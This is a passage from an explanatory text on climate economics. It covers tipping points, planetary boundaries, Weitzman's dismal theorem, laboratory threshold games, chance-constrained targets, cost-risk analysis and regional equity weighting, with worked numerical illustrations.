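Most tipping points are irreversible on any timescale people care about, although Armstrong McKay and colleagues allow for exceptions. In Greenland, for example, a full ice sheet can grow only if warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5°C, but an existing sheet can survive at higher temperatures. Regrowing a lost ice sheet would therefore require cooling the planet almost to its pre-industrial temperature, not just to slightly below the temperature at which the ice began to collapse.

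But a change can be irreversible and still count for little in a cost-benefit analysis. The West Antarctic ice sheet would take about 2,000 years to collapse, or at least 500 if warming goes far past the threshold. At a discount rate of 1%, a loss of $1 trillion in 2,000 years counts as about $2,300 today. Some of the damage comes much earlier, because the sea starts rising faster long before the ice is gone, but most of it is discounted to almost nothing. Whether to accept that result depends on the dispute about discounting, which research on the ice sheet can't resolve.

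Not every tipping point is a disaster. One of the sixteen is a greening of the Sahel, and a few others would cool the planet slightly, though a sudden cooling of the North Atlantic would do serious harm.

### Planetary boundaries

One response to uncertainty about where a threshold lies is to set the limit at the cautious end of the range. Rockström and his colleagues took this approach in 2009 when they proposed planetary boundaries for nine global systems. As Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air because evidence from ancient climates suggests that the polar ice sheets tipped somewhere between 350 and 550.

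If doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million eventually causes 3°C of warming, 350 parts per million corresponds to about 1°C and 550 to about 2.9°C. That temperature range is almost the same as the current range for West Antarctica's tipping point. The planetary boundary is at the bottom of the range, 350 parts per million, so it is much stricter than the Paris goal, and the atmosphere has been above it for years.

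Crossing a planetary boundary means entering a zone of rising risk, not that anything has collapsed. According to Rural 21's *How the world can develop without ruining itself*, a 2023 study found that humanity had crossed six of the nine boundaries, which include climate, ocean acidity, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and the living world. A 2025 study led by Detlef van Vuuren projected that the world would still exceed the boundaries for climate, nitrogen, phosphorus and the living world in 2100, even if governments combined a 1.5°C climate policy with a worldwide shift to eating little meat, half as much food waste, and more efficient use of water and fertilizer. No policy in the study keeps the world within all the boundaries, so in the terms of the tolerable windows approach, the window is empty for at least 75 years. The boundaries can still guide the direction of policy,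 but they can't separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

A common objection is that many of these systems have no global threshold. Fertilizer runoff can suddenly choke a lake with algae, but each lake has its own tipping point, and using a tonne less nitrogen in Denmark does nothing for a lake in China, so the world total is a poor guide to the danger. Armstrong McKay and colleagues leave out methane hydrates for the same reason. Defenders can answer that a global limit is still useful where many local losses add up, but that limit then rests on a judgment about how much loss is too much, like any other guardrail. The climate boundary has a better claim to a physical basis, because large ice sheets have tipping points.

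### What tipping points cost in economic models

Economists long left tipping points out of their models or included them crudely. In 2014, Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger represented one as a sudden jump in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In 2015, Thomas Lontzek, Yongyang Cai and colleagues represented tipping as a cut in world output, and concluded that the risk calls for strict climate policy. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, credit such studies with putting the subject on economists' agenda, but consider their tipping points physically unrealistic and hard to calibrate. The results depend heavily on the size of the assumed jump or cut, which is close to a guess.

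To get estimates with a physical basis, Dietz and colleagues found 52 economic papers on tipping points, selected the 21 that represent at least some of the underlying physics, and rebuilt the tipping points from these papers in a single model. They ran the model 10,000 times with eight tipping points and without them. Some, such as permafrost thaw, unfold gradually in the model, while others, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, may start in any year, with a probability that rises with temperature.

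On average, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 a tonne, or by 24.5%. Methane hydrates alone added 13.1%, permafrost 8.4%, West Antarctica 2.9% and Greenland 1.8%. When the discount rate, the damages and other inputs also varied, the average increase was 42.8%, with a 95% range from slightly below zero to 186%. In about a tenth of those runs, the tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon.

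Together, the eight tipping points lower world consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming, the same amount that DICE-2023 adds for tipping points. In the one-period illustration used earlier for the shadow price, removing that 1% from the damage function would raise optimal warming from 2.7°C to 3.0°C. So tipping points of this size noticeably lower the optimum, but leave it far above 1.5°C.

There are several reasons to doubt that the true effect is this small. The loss grows only from 1% at 3°C to 1.4% at 6°C, even though 6°C is far above most of the thresholds in the table. For the Amazon, the model counts only the carbon from the dying forest, about five years' worth of fossil fuel emissions, and leaves out the lost species and rainfall. It treats a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation as a benefit because it spares northwestern Europe some warming, but omits the effects on fisheries,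 winds and rain. Steve Keen and others criticized the paper in a letter, and the title of the published reply describes the estimates as "a probable lower bound".

One part of the estimate may be too high, though. More than half of the 24.5% comes from methane hydrates, which have no tipping point under the stricter definition. The increase in the social cost of carbon ranges from 4 to 49%, depending on how much methane the hydrates release in the model. The other seven tipping points alone would add only about 11%.

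The losses were also spread unevenly across runs, which the average does not show. When the team assumed that people are more averse to risk, the average increase rose to 58%, but the median was only 22%. A few very bad runs accounted for most of the gap between the two.

### Why an unknown threshold has no cliff

Petschel-Held and colleagues conceded that a threshold at an unknown temperature doesn't justify a hard limit. Suppose, for example, that crossing a threshold reduces output by 3%, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1°C and 3°C. Each extra tenth of a degree in that range then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of having crossed it, and so adds 0.15% of output to the expected loss. The expected loss therefore rises steadily across the range, even though the actual loss jumps at the threshold.

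The one-period illustration shows what this does to policy. The costs and ordinary damages are the same as before, and the table gives the best level of warming for different losses from crossing the threshold:

| Loss from crossing | Threshold known to be at 2°C | Threshold anywhere from 1 to 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7°C | 2.7°C |
| 1% of output | 2.0°C | 2.5°C |
| 3% of output | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |
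| 5% of output | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| 10% of output | 2.0°C | 1.0°C |

If the threshold is known to be at 2°C, cost-benefit analysis sets a hard limit there as long as crossing it would reduce output by more than about half a percent. The limit is the same whether the loss is 1% or 10%. If the threshold is uncertain, the optimal temperature falls gradually as the loss grows, and 2°C is optimal only for one particular size of loss.

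Uncertainty can still justify a strict limit. In this example, once the loss exceeds about 7.3% of output, the best choice is to stay at 1°C, the bottom of the range. Cost-benefit optimization then gives the same limit as the planetary-boundary approach, but only because the range has a definite lower end. If the probability of tipping instead fades gradually towards zero at low temperatures, as it probably does in reality, there is no clear lower bound at which to set the limit, and the optimizer must again weigh a little more safety against a little more cost.

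### Weitzman's dismal theorem

This reasoning assumes that the loss is finite. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change may be infinite, in which case the calculation fails. He called this result the dismal theorem and presented it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009). The argument has three steps.

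If scientists knew that the possible outcomes followed a bell curve and knew its spread, they could practically rule out the extreme ones. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be larger than the data suggest. Once they allow for this, the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get worse. More data improves estimates for ordinary outcomes but helps very little with extreme ones, because those are almost never observed.

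Weitzman illustrated this with 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Averaged roughly, the studies implied a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. After adding greenhouse gases that warming might release from soils and the seabed, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but said that nobody had a clearly better method.

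In the second step, he assumed the kind of welfare function that most climate models use. In DICE, the well-being of someone with consumption c is proportional to −1/√c, so it falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

Expected welfare is the sum of each outcome's well-being multiplied by its probability. If well-being falls faster than the probabilities shrink, each worse outcome adds a larger loss than the one before, and the expected loss has no finite bound.

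Nordhaus worked out a simpler version in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010). Let the probability density of very low consumption be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and let φ again be the elasticity of marginal utility. Expected welfare is finite only if

φ < k + 2.

With φ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, a tenfold drop in consumption makes an outcome about 316 times less likely and 32 times worse. Each further tenfold drop therefore adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. With φ = 3.5 and k = 1, a tenfold drop makes an outcome 100 times less likely but about 316 times worse, so the total grows without limit.

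With φ at 1.5, as in the DICE-2023 working paper, the sum is always finite in Nordhaus's version but not in Weitzman's, because Weitzman puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-zero consumption far more likely. Whether the expected loss is infinite therefore depends on a technical choice that can't be settled by observation.

### Nordhaus's reply and the value of survival

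Nordhaus thought that a society with Weitzman's welfare function would behave absurdly. If deflecting an asteroid that might hit the Earth cost $10 trillion, such a society would pay it even if the chance of an impact were one in a number with a million zeros, because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Nobody would pay that much to avoid so small a risk. People accept tiny risks of death to save money or time, so they must regard death as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

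To keep the expected loss finite, Weitzman introduced a number similar to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. His version measures how much consumption society would give up to lower the risk of losing civilization, or the natural world as we know it. He accepted that the results then depend critically on this number, which he expected to be very large.

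Suppose a policy removes a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilization ends. If survival is worth 100 years of world output, the policy is worth a tenth of one year's output. If survival is worth 10,000 years of output, the policy is worth ten years' output, and almost no sacrifice would be too great. No market price shows which figure is right. How people value small risks to their own lives is a poor guide, because civilization carries on after one person dies. Weitzman's repair therefore saves cost-benefit analysis formally, but the answer now comes from a value judgment at least as contestable as a guardrail.

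Nordhaus's other objection is more damaging to the use of the theorem in policy. Weitzman's model contains no policies, so although it shows that the expected loss of welfare is unbounded if climate change continues, it can't show that any particular measure would help. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are irrelevant to the choice between policies. The theorem also can't justify a limit of 2°C or any other temperature. If the climate's response to carbon dioxide has a fat tail, it has one at today's concentration too, so a path aimed at 2°C would also have an infinite expected loss, and the theorem can't rank it above one aimed at 3°C.

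Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough to trigger Weitzman's theorem. He argued that evidence from ancient climates puts a secure, though fairly high, upper bound on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in consumption weren't extreme enough for the theorem to apply. The record of past collapses is weak support, because we can learn little from wars and depressions about a world 10°C warmer, and Weitzman's point was that the worst outcomes lie outside experience.

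The abstract of *Testing the dismal theorem* reports testing the theorem on estimates of the social cost of carbon from three common models. Two don't support the theorem, the third does at low discount rates, and previously published estimates give it qualified support. But a model can only contain the extremes its builders put in, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the climate.

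In a later reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The idea that still stands is that a model that leaves out unlikely disasters may leave out most of the expected loss. Nordhaus agrees that tail events can matter a great deal, and he suggests a way to check whether they do. An engineer deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings could first plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the safe distance eventually stops growing, the analysis has covered enough of the rare events. If it keeps growing, no best policy exists. Climate economists could run the same check on the optimal temperature. Unlike the theorem, it would show whether the extremes change the decision.

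### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

A known threshold can also discourage governments from free-riding. If everyone knew that one more tonne would trigger a disaster, nobody would want to emit it. Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 University of Magdeburg students in groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, no matter who gave it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before giving any chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Nobody told them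 that the game was about the climate.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In a second condition, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached it. In the remaining two conditions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized spinning wheel set it after everyone had chosen. Of the 20 groups in these conditions, 16 gave so little that the loss was certain, the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all 20 suffered it. With an uncertain threshold, the groups proposed higher targets, about 167 chips instead of 150, but gave only about half as many chips.

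The incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects the others to give 15 chips each can save €6 by giving nothing, but then loses €15. With a threshold that could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point once the pool holds 100. The student pays €1 for that chip and gets back €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave, but each student does better by keeping the chip.

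It follows that cooperation should depend on how wide the uncertain range is. An expensive chip pays for itself only if it lowers the risk enough, and with these payoffs the range has to be narrower than 15.8 chips. In their 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges with the same midpoint:

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
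|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by only five chips on each side ended this success. The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those from 2012, apparently because they come from the same games, so they don't count as a replication.

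Governments may behave differently from students playing once for a few euros. Real countries also differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, while the players were identical in both. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who is playing, and the uncertainty about the climate is far greater than in the condition that partly worked. In that condition, players knew the threshold to within about 3%, while for the West Antarctic ice sheet the top of the range is three times the bottom. Better science is unlikely to narrow that range enough in time.

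A larger catastrophe could make up for some of the uncertainty. In the game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make cooperation stable even with a range of 100 chips. The economic models can't determine whether the real losses are that large compared with the cost of cutting emissions.

Agreeing on a limit such as 2°C doesn't solve the problem. A natural threshold deters free riders because crossing it hurts them, but passing a limit that governments have chosen causes no particular harm. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that penalize free riders. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that didn't join, which cost them more than they gained by continuing to make ozone-destroying chemicals.

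## Limits stated as probabilities, and what happens when knowledge improves

Even if every government kept its promises on emissions, nobody could guarantee that warming would stay below 2°C, because scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause.

*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) combined DICE-2016 with 1,001 versions of a climate model, all consistent with past observations. In a scenario designed to keep warming well below 2°C, peak warming still ranged from 1.5 to 2.2°C across the middle 90% of versions. The program adjusted emissions to each version's climate, as if governments knew which one was right, so a single emissions path for all of them would probably lead to a wider range.

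### From a limit to a chance constraint

Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty*, argue that a temperature limit should therefore be a limit on the probability of crossing that temperature. Economists call this a chance constraint, a limit that must be met with at least a stated probability. The cheapest policy then solves this problem:

minimize C(E), subject to P(Tmax > 2°C) ≤ Q

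The rule is to choose the emissions path E with the lowest cost C, provided that the chance of its highest temperature, Tmax, exceeding 2°C is no greater than Q. Banks use nearly the same rule when they cap the loss that a portfolio may suffer with a given probability. If the guardrail must hold with certainty, Q is zero, and probably no path satisfies the rule.

Q is usually set at one in three. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, trace this choice to the 2011 UN climate talks, where governments spoke of a "likely chance" of staying below 2°C or 1.5°C. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%.

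The choice of probability matters a great deal. The 2026 indicators in Earth System Science Data give these carbon budgets for 2°C, counted from the start of 2026. The last column divides each by current emissions of about 42 billion tonnes a year:

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of CO2) | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1,310 | 31 |
| 50% | 1,050 | 25 |
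| 67% | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 690 | 16 |
| 90% | 600 | 14 |

Raising the required chance of staying below 2°C from 50% to 83% removes about a third of the carbon budget. Lowering the limit to 1.8°C while keeping the chance at 50% has almost the same effect, leaving a budget of 680 billion tonnes. A politician who announces a 2°C limit without a probability therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever calculates the budget.

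These percentages account for uncertainty about how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide in the short term, but not about future emissions of other gases or warming that may continue after emissions stop. When the researchers include such uncertainties, some budgets for low limits and high probabilities become negative, which means the world would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to meet those limits with the required probability.

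### When better information makes a policy more expensive

Scientists will learn more about the climate's response, and a chance constraint handles this badly. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose the world would emit 2,000 units of carbon dioxide without climate policy, and that keeping emissions to a smaller budget costs

(2,000 − budget)² / 10,000.

There is a two-in-three chance that the emissions budget for keeping warming below 2°C is 1,200 units, and a one-in-three chance that it is 600. A government that must have at least a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C can therefore emit 1,200 units, at a cost of 64.

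Now suppose scientists will discover the true budget before anyone has emitted anything, and the rule must still hold afterwards. Once the government knows the true budget, any policy either meets the limit or breaks it. A two-in-three chance is no longer possible, so the government has to comply with certainty. If the budget is 1,200, this again costs 64. If it is 600, the cost is 196. The expected cost is

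2/3 × 64 + 1/3 × 196 = 108.

The discovery raises the expected cost by 44, so the information has a value of −44. A government that followed the rule and otherwise cared only about cost would pay to prevent the research.

If the news comes later, the rule may be impossible to follow. Suppose the world has already emitted 700 units when scientists find that the budget is 600. Unless someone can take carbon dioxide out of the air, no policy can comply. The government could avoid this only by keeping emissions within 600 units until the news arrives, as if it already knew that the worst case was true.

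Real climate models have no clear worst case, because very high values of climate sensitivity are unlikely but not impossible. Held, Neubersch and Roth (2020), in *Evaluating Delayed Climate Policy by Cost-Risk Analysis*, point out that allowing for both this tail and future learning leads to a recommendation to cut emissions as fast as possible, much as Weitzman's fat tails do in cost-benefit analysis. According to Neubersch and colleagues, some modelers avoid the problem by cutting off the upper end of the climate sensitivity distribution.

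Good news saves no money in the illustration, but the paradox can occur even when it does. Schmidt and colleagues use an example with three equally likely values of climate sensitivity and a required chance of 50%. Suppose the matching budgets are 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units, with the same cost formula as before. Without information, the government can emit 1,200 units at a cost of 64. With information, it pays 4, 64 or 196, which averages 88. Information therefore has a value of −24. The cost curve gets steeper as the budget shrinks, so bad news adds more to the cost than good news saves.

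### What goes wrong

Information can't normally hurt a single decision-maker, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Schmidt and colleagues explain that a chance constraint removes this option, because new information changes which policies are allowed. In the first illustration, the bad news rules out emitting 1,200 units, which was acceptable before.

The calculation also includes the cost of meeting the limit but not the benefit. The extra 44 raises the chance of staying below 2°C from two in three to certainty. After bad news, the government pays 132 more than it would have paid without the information, so the information is valuable if avoiding the extra warming is worth more than 132. A cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't estimate that benefit, so it can't show whether the research is worthwhile.

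Mathematicians knew about these problems long before climate economists did. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in 1959, and Blau described the negative value of information in 1974. Schmidt and colleagues note that chance constraints remain common in fields such as groundwater cleanup and air quality management. They work well there if people expect to learn little or can easily change their plans when they learn more. In climate policy, people expect to learn a good deal, and plans are hard to change because power plants last for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

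One fix could be to apply the two-in-three rule to the average over all possible discoveries instead of to each one separately. In the first illustration, the government could then emit 1,200 units after good news and all 2,000 after bad news. Its overall chance of staying below 2°C would still be two in three, and its expected cost would fall to about 43. But it would give up on climate policy when it learned that the climate was more dangerous than expected. Schmidt and colleagues reject this, since a government that gets bad news shouldn't do nothing just because the news could have been better.

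### Cost-risk analysis

Schmidt and colleagues proposed cost-risk analysis instead, a method that replaces the strict limit with a penalty for the risk of exceeding it. Their first version penalized the probability of crossing 2°C, regardless of how far warming went past it. Neubersch and colleagues found that this version could also lead a government to abandon climate policy after bad news.

Suppose the penalty for crossing 2°C is 150. Without information, the government emits 1,200 units. Cutting emissions to that level costs 64, and a one-in-three chance of the penalty adds 50, for an expected total of 114. If the government learns that the budget is 600, complying would cost 196, which is more than the penalty, so it crosses the limit. Further emissions don't raise the penalty, so it emits all 2,000 units.

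Neubersch and colleagues therefore made the penalty grow with every degree above the limit and every year spent there. Their version maximizes

W = Σₜ Σₛ pₛ × [U(t,s) − β × R(T(t,s))] × e^(−δt), where R(T) = max(0, T − 2°C).

Each s is one possible state of the world, such as a particular value of climate sensitivity, and pₛ is its probability. U is the well-being people get from consumption, T is the temperature, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. R is zero up to 2°C and rises linearly above that. The weight β determines how much well-being society would give up to avoid a year one degree above the limit.

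Nobody can observe β, so the researchers infer it from the original target. They first assume that nobody will learn anything new, and calculate the best emissions path for a trial value of β. They raise β if that path has less than a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, and lower it if the chance is higher. Once the chance is 66%, they keep that β and let the decision-maker learn. *Cost risk analysis* (Held, 2019) presents this as a dynamically consistent way to make decisions under climate targets, meaning that the plan that is best today, including its responses to each possible discovery, is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

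In the illustration, warming is roughly proportional to emissions, so we can charge the penalty on each unit above the true budget. Any penalty between 0.16 and 0.48 per unit makes 1,200 the best choice without information. (The range exists only because the illustration has two possible budgets. With a continuous range of possibilities, a single value would fit.) The table compares two such penalties with the earlier rules:

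| Rule | Emissions without information | Emissions after good news | Emissions after bad news | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-in-three chance after every discovery | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 | −44 |
| Two-in-three chance on average | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,000 | +21 |
| Penalty of 0.24 per excess unit | 1,200 | 1,200 | 800 | +5 |
| Penalty of 0.36 per excess unit | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 | +28 |

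With either penalty, information has a positive value, because the calculation now includes the harm that information helps to avoid. The method also gives an answer if the world has already emitted 700 units when the bad news comes. Emissions should stop at once under the higher penalty, and once they reach 800 units under the lower one.

### What the information is worth

Neubersch and colleagues applied the method in MIND-L, a model of the world economy with a fossil and a renewable energy sector. They estimate that learning the climate's exact response in 2015 instead of 2075 would have been worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year, depending on the discount rate and risk aversion. The upper estimate is about a third of the cost of cutting emissions. Held (2015) puts the value of perfect climate information under a 2°C policy at hundreds of billions of euros a year.

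These figures are upper bounds on the value of real research, which narrows the uncertainty gradually and never removes it completely. Delay also reduces the value, halving it after about 15 years at low discount rates and after a little over five years at high ones. Nobody learned the exact response in 2015, so the world has already lost part of this value.

The benefit of better knowledge about the climate depends on how strict the target is. If society insists on a high chance of staying below 2°C, most of the benefit comes from being able to emit more when the climate turns out to be less sensitive than feared. If society accepts a low chance, nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding dangerous warming when the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected.

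Governments also have to decide whether to cut emissions more or less while they wait for better information. Early cuts keep a strict limit achievable, but they waste some money if the danger turns out to be small. In a thesis that reprints the paper by Schmidt and colleagues, co-author Alexander Lorenz reports that the prospect of learning usually has little effect on near-term policy in cost-benefit models. The exception is learning about a damaging threshold within a narrow window of time. Extra cuts beforehand then make it possible to avoid the threshold, and most of the value of the information depends on making them. If the information comes early enough, governments can wait and react to it.

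### After the target is missed

A strict limit gives no guidance once the world can't meet it, as with the 1.5°C limit in DICE-2023. Held and colleagues used cost-risk analysis to ask what a supporter of the 2°C target should do in that situation. They took β from the target as it stood in 2010 and kept it fixed while they delayed the start of climate policy.

If policy starts in 2030, the warming limit with about a two-in-three chance of being met rises from 2°C to 2.3°C. If policy starts in 2050, the limit rises to about 2.8°C. A 40-year delay doubles the total loss of welfare, entirely because of the additional warming. The cost of cutting emissions falls with delay, so a government that ignored the risk would have a reason to keep waiting.

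If cuts start any time after 2020, the best policy is to reduce emissions by 13.3% a year, the fastest rate the model allows. The model has no carbon capture or removal, so it may overstate how much warming a delay makes unavoidable. But the model gives supporters of the target a reason to keep cutting emissions after they have missed it, which the original chance constraint can't provide.

### Does the guardrail survive?

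Supporters of cost-risk analysis can say that it does. The method takes its limit from politics, and warming below 2°C carries no penalty. In the 2014 study, it also produced nearly the same emissions until 2050 as a strict two-in-three rule. After that, it led to somewhat deeper cuts, because the decision-maker still gained from reducing the remaining risk of exceeding 2°C.

Held and colleagues compare the 2°C target to a speed limit, which politicians also choose based on evidence and caution. A driver slightly over the limit has no reason to go as fast as the car can. On this view, a penalty that grows with the excess reflects the purpose of the limit better than a strict rule does.

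Critics can reply that the method is cost-benefit analysis with a damage function inferred from politics. It allows any amount of warming if the savings are large enough. In the illustration, the government with the lower penalty learns that the safe budget is 600 units and deliberately emits 800. Held and colleagues themselves write that they reinterpret temperature targets "through the lens of a CBA", with a willingness to pay in place of the damage function.

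That willingness to pay has a weak basis, because nobody asked the negotiators how much they would pay to avoid a year at 3°C. They agreed on the word "likely", which means at least 66%, and the calibration uses the lowest probability that fits. Like a shadow price, the inferred penalty also depends on the model's abatement costs. If cutting emissions cost half as much in the illustration, the penalties that make 1,200 the best choice would be half as large.

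The straight-line penalty, another assumption, treats 4°C as only twice as bad as 3°C. People who support the limit because they fear a catastrophe would probably reject that. Neubersch and colleagues chose this penalty as the mildest form that reliably keeps a government from giving up after bad news. When they tried much steeper penalties, the value of information changed by no more than 6%, but someone worried about catastrophes would care more about the effect on emissions.

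The critics are right about the structure of the method. Cost-risk analysis keeps 2°C as the point where the penalty begins, but drops the rule that no acceptable policy may cross it. This suits someone who supports the target as a practical substitute for damage estimates they distrust. A voter who thinks rich countries have no right to flood an island would still object, because the method weighs violations of that principle against the cost of cutting emissions.

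She could instead keep a strict limit and let legislators revise it as scientists learn more. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 provided for considering a stricter goal in light of new science. Schmidt and colleagues object that analysts couldn't work out how much to cut emissions now without knowing how legislators will respond to each discovery. A legislature can revise its targets without deciding its responses in advance, but earlier emissions may have already ruled out the limit it wants.

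### Separating known damage from precaution

In his doctoral thesis, *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis*, Avakumović (2025) develops cost-benefit-risk analysis, which combines the penalty with an ordinary damage function. The modeler adds the damages that economists can estimate and reduces the penalty so that the best path still just meets the target. A smaller remaining penalty means that known damages can explain more of the target.

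Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz applied this to a 2°C target with a 65% chance of success, counting damage to agriculture, labor productivity and human health. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), these damages explain 58% of the risk the target implies. With an updated climate model, they also found that ordinary cost-risk analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis gave nearly the same results, and that uncertainty about climate sensitivity affected the recommended policy more than uncertainty about damages did.

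The other 42% could be harms that the damage function leaves out, such as lost species and tipping points, or the target could be stricter than the harm justifies. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it infers the total risk from the target itself. Critics of the target can still use it to see how much unmeasured harm they would have to rule out. If later estimates of known damage exceeded the total implied risk, cost-benefit analysis would recommend a stricter target than the one governments chose.

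## Who bears the damage: equity weights, regions and consent

A loss of 3% of world output could mean that everyone loses 3%, or that some countries lose half their income while others gain. DICE treats these cases alike because it models the world as one average consumer.

### Losses by region

Losses from climate change vary widely around the global average. In *Measuring the macroeconomic cost of climate change from the ground up*, Baptista, Costa and Unsal (2026) modeled heat stress, floods, crop conditions and sea level rise in 927 regions of 186 countries. Under current policies, they expect world output per person in 2100 to be 6.3% lower than it would be under the historical climate. For members of the OECD, most of them rich, the loss is 3.1%. With high emissions, the losses rise to 18% for the world and 9% for the OECD. Hot regions at low latitudes tend to lose the most. In the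 Philippines, high emissions could cut output by as much as 20% by 2070, according to Manila Bulletin's *Climate change could cut Philippine GDP by 20% by 2070, OECD says* (2026).

The 2015 study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel implies a much wider gap. According to a summary quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, average income in the poorest 40% of countries falls by 75% by 2100, while the richest 20% of countries may gain slightly. Many rich countries are cold, and in the study's model warming helps cold economies grow.

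The gains are harder to believe than the losses. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025), a critique of this kind of research, points out that in the same study the richest country ends up four times as rich with climate change as without it, while the poorest loses 90% of its income. Eos' *Climate change could slash global GDP 24% by 2100* reports that a more recent study found losses in all countries, "hot and cold, rich and poor alike".

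Economists also disagree about why poor countries lose more. Some assume that poverty makes an economy vulnerable, so growth will protect people. Others assume that heat itself causes the damage, so a hot country stays exposed even after it gets rich. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) supports the second view. In regions with an average temperature of 25°C, one more degree reduces growth in output per person by 1.7% if the region is poor and by 1.5% if it is rich.

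But the same study shows how uncertain the totals are. Its estimates from year-to-year weather imply that 2°C of warming would lower world output per person by about 35% in 2100, while those from longer-term changes show no statistically significant effect on the world average. The evidence that hot countries do worse is much stronger than the evidence on how much any of them will lose.

### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

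Losing $1,000 is a nuisance for a rich family and a disaster for a poor one. An equity weight accounts for this by counting a dollar of loss more heavily when it falls on a poorer person:

weight = (reference income / regional income)^φ

φ is the elasticity of marginal utility, the same number that DICE uses to compare richer and poorer generations. The analyst multiplies each region's loss by its weight before adding up the losses. The weights depend strongly on φ:

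| Regional income | φ = 1 | φ = 1.4 | φ = 1.5 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the reference income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Equal to it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-third of it | 3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 9 |
| One-tenth of it | 10 | 25 | 32 | 100 |

The weights can reverse a conclusion. Suppose one more tonne of carbon dioxide benefits a cold, rich region by $20 and costs a region with a tenth of its income $10. Without weights, the tonne does $10 of net good. With φ at 1.5 and the rich region's income as the reference, the loss counts as about $316, so the tonne does almost $300 of net harm. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009), in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that weights can change the sign of the social cost of carbon in this way, and that weighted estimates are generally much higher than unweighted ones. Adding up losses by country instead of by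 region can also more than double the estimate, depending on the assumed distribution of income within regions, because regional average incomes conceal how poor the poorest countries are.

The United States came close to adopting such weights. In November 2023, the White House budget office allowed federal agencies to use them, with a suggested φ of 1.4 and the median American income as the reference. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated that the weights alone would raise the social cost of carbon almost eightfold, because the median American is richer than about 90% of the world's population and most climate damage falls on poorer people. The weighted figure was $400 a tonne with pure time preference of 1.5% and more than $1,300 with 0.1%, compared with the official unweighted figure of $190 at the time.

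No American agency had used income weights when Prest and colleagues wrote, and the federal government has since abandoned the social cost of carbon. Germany uses equity weights in its official estimate.

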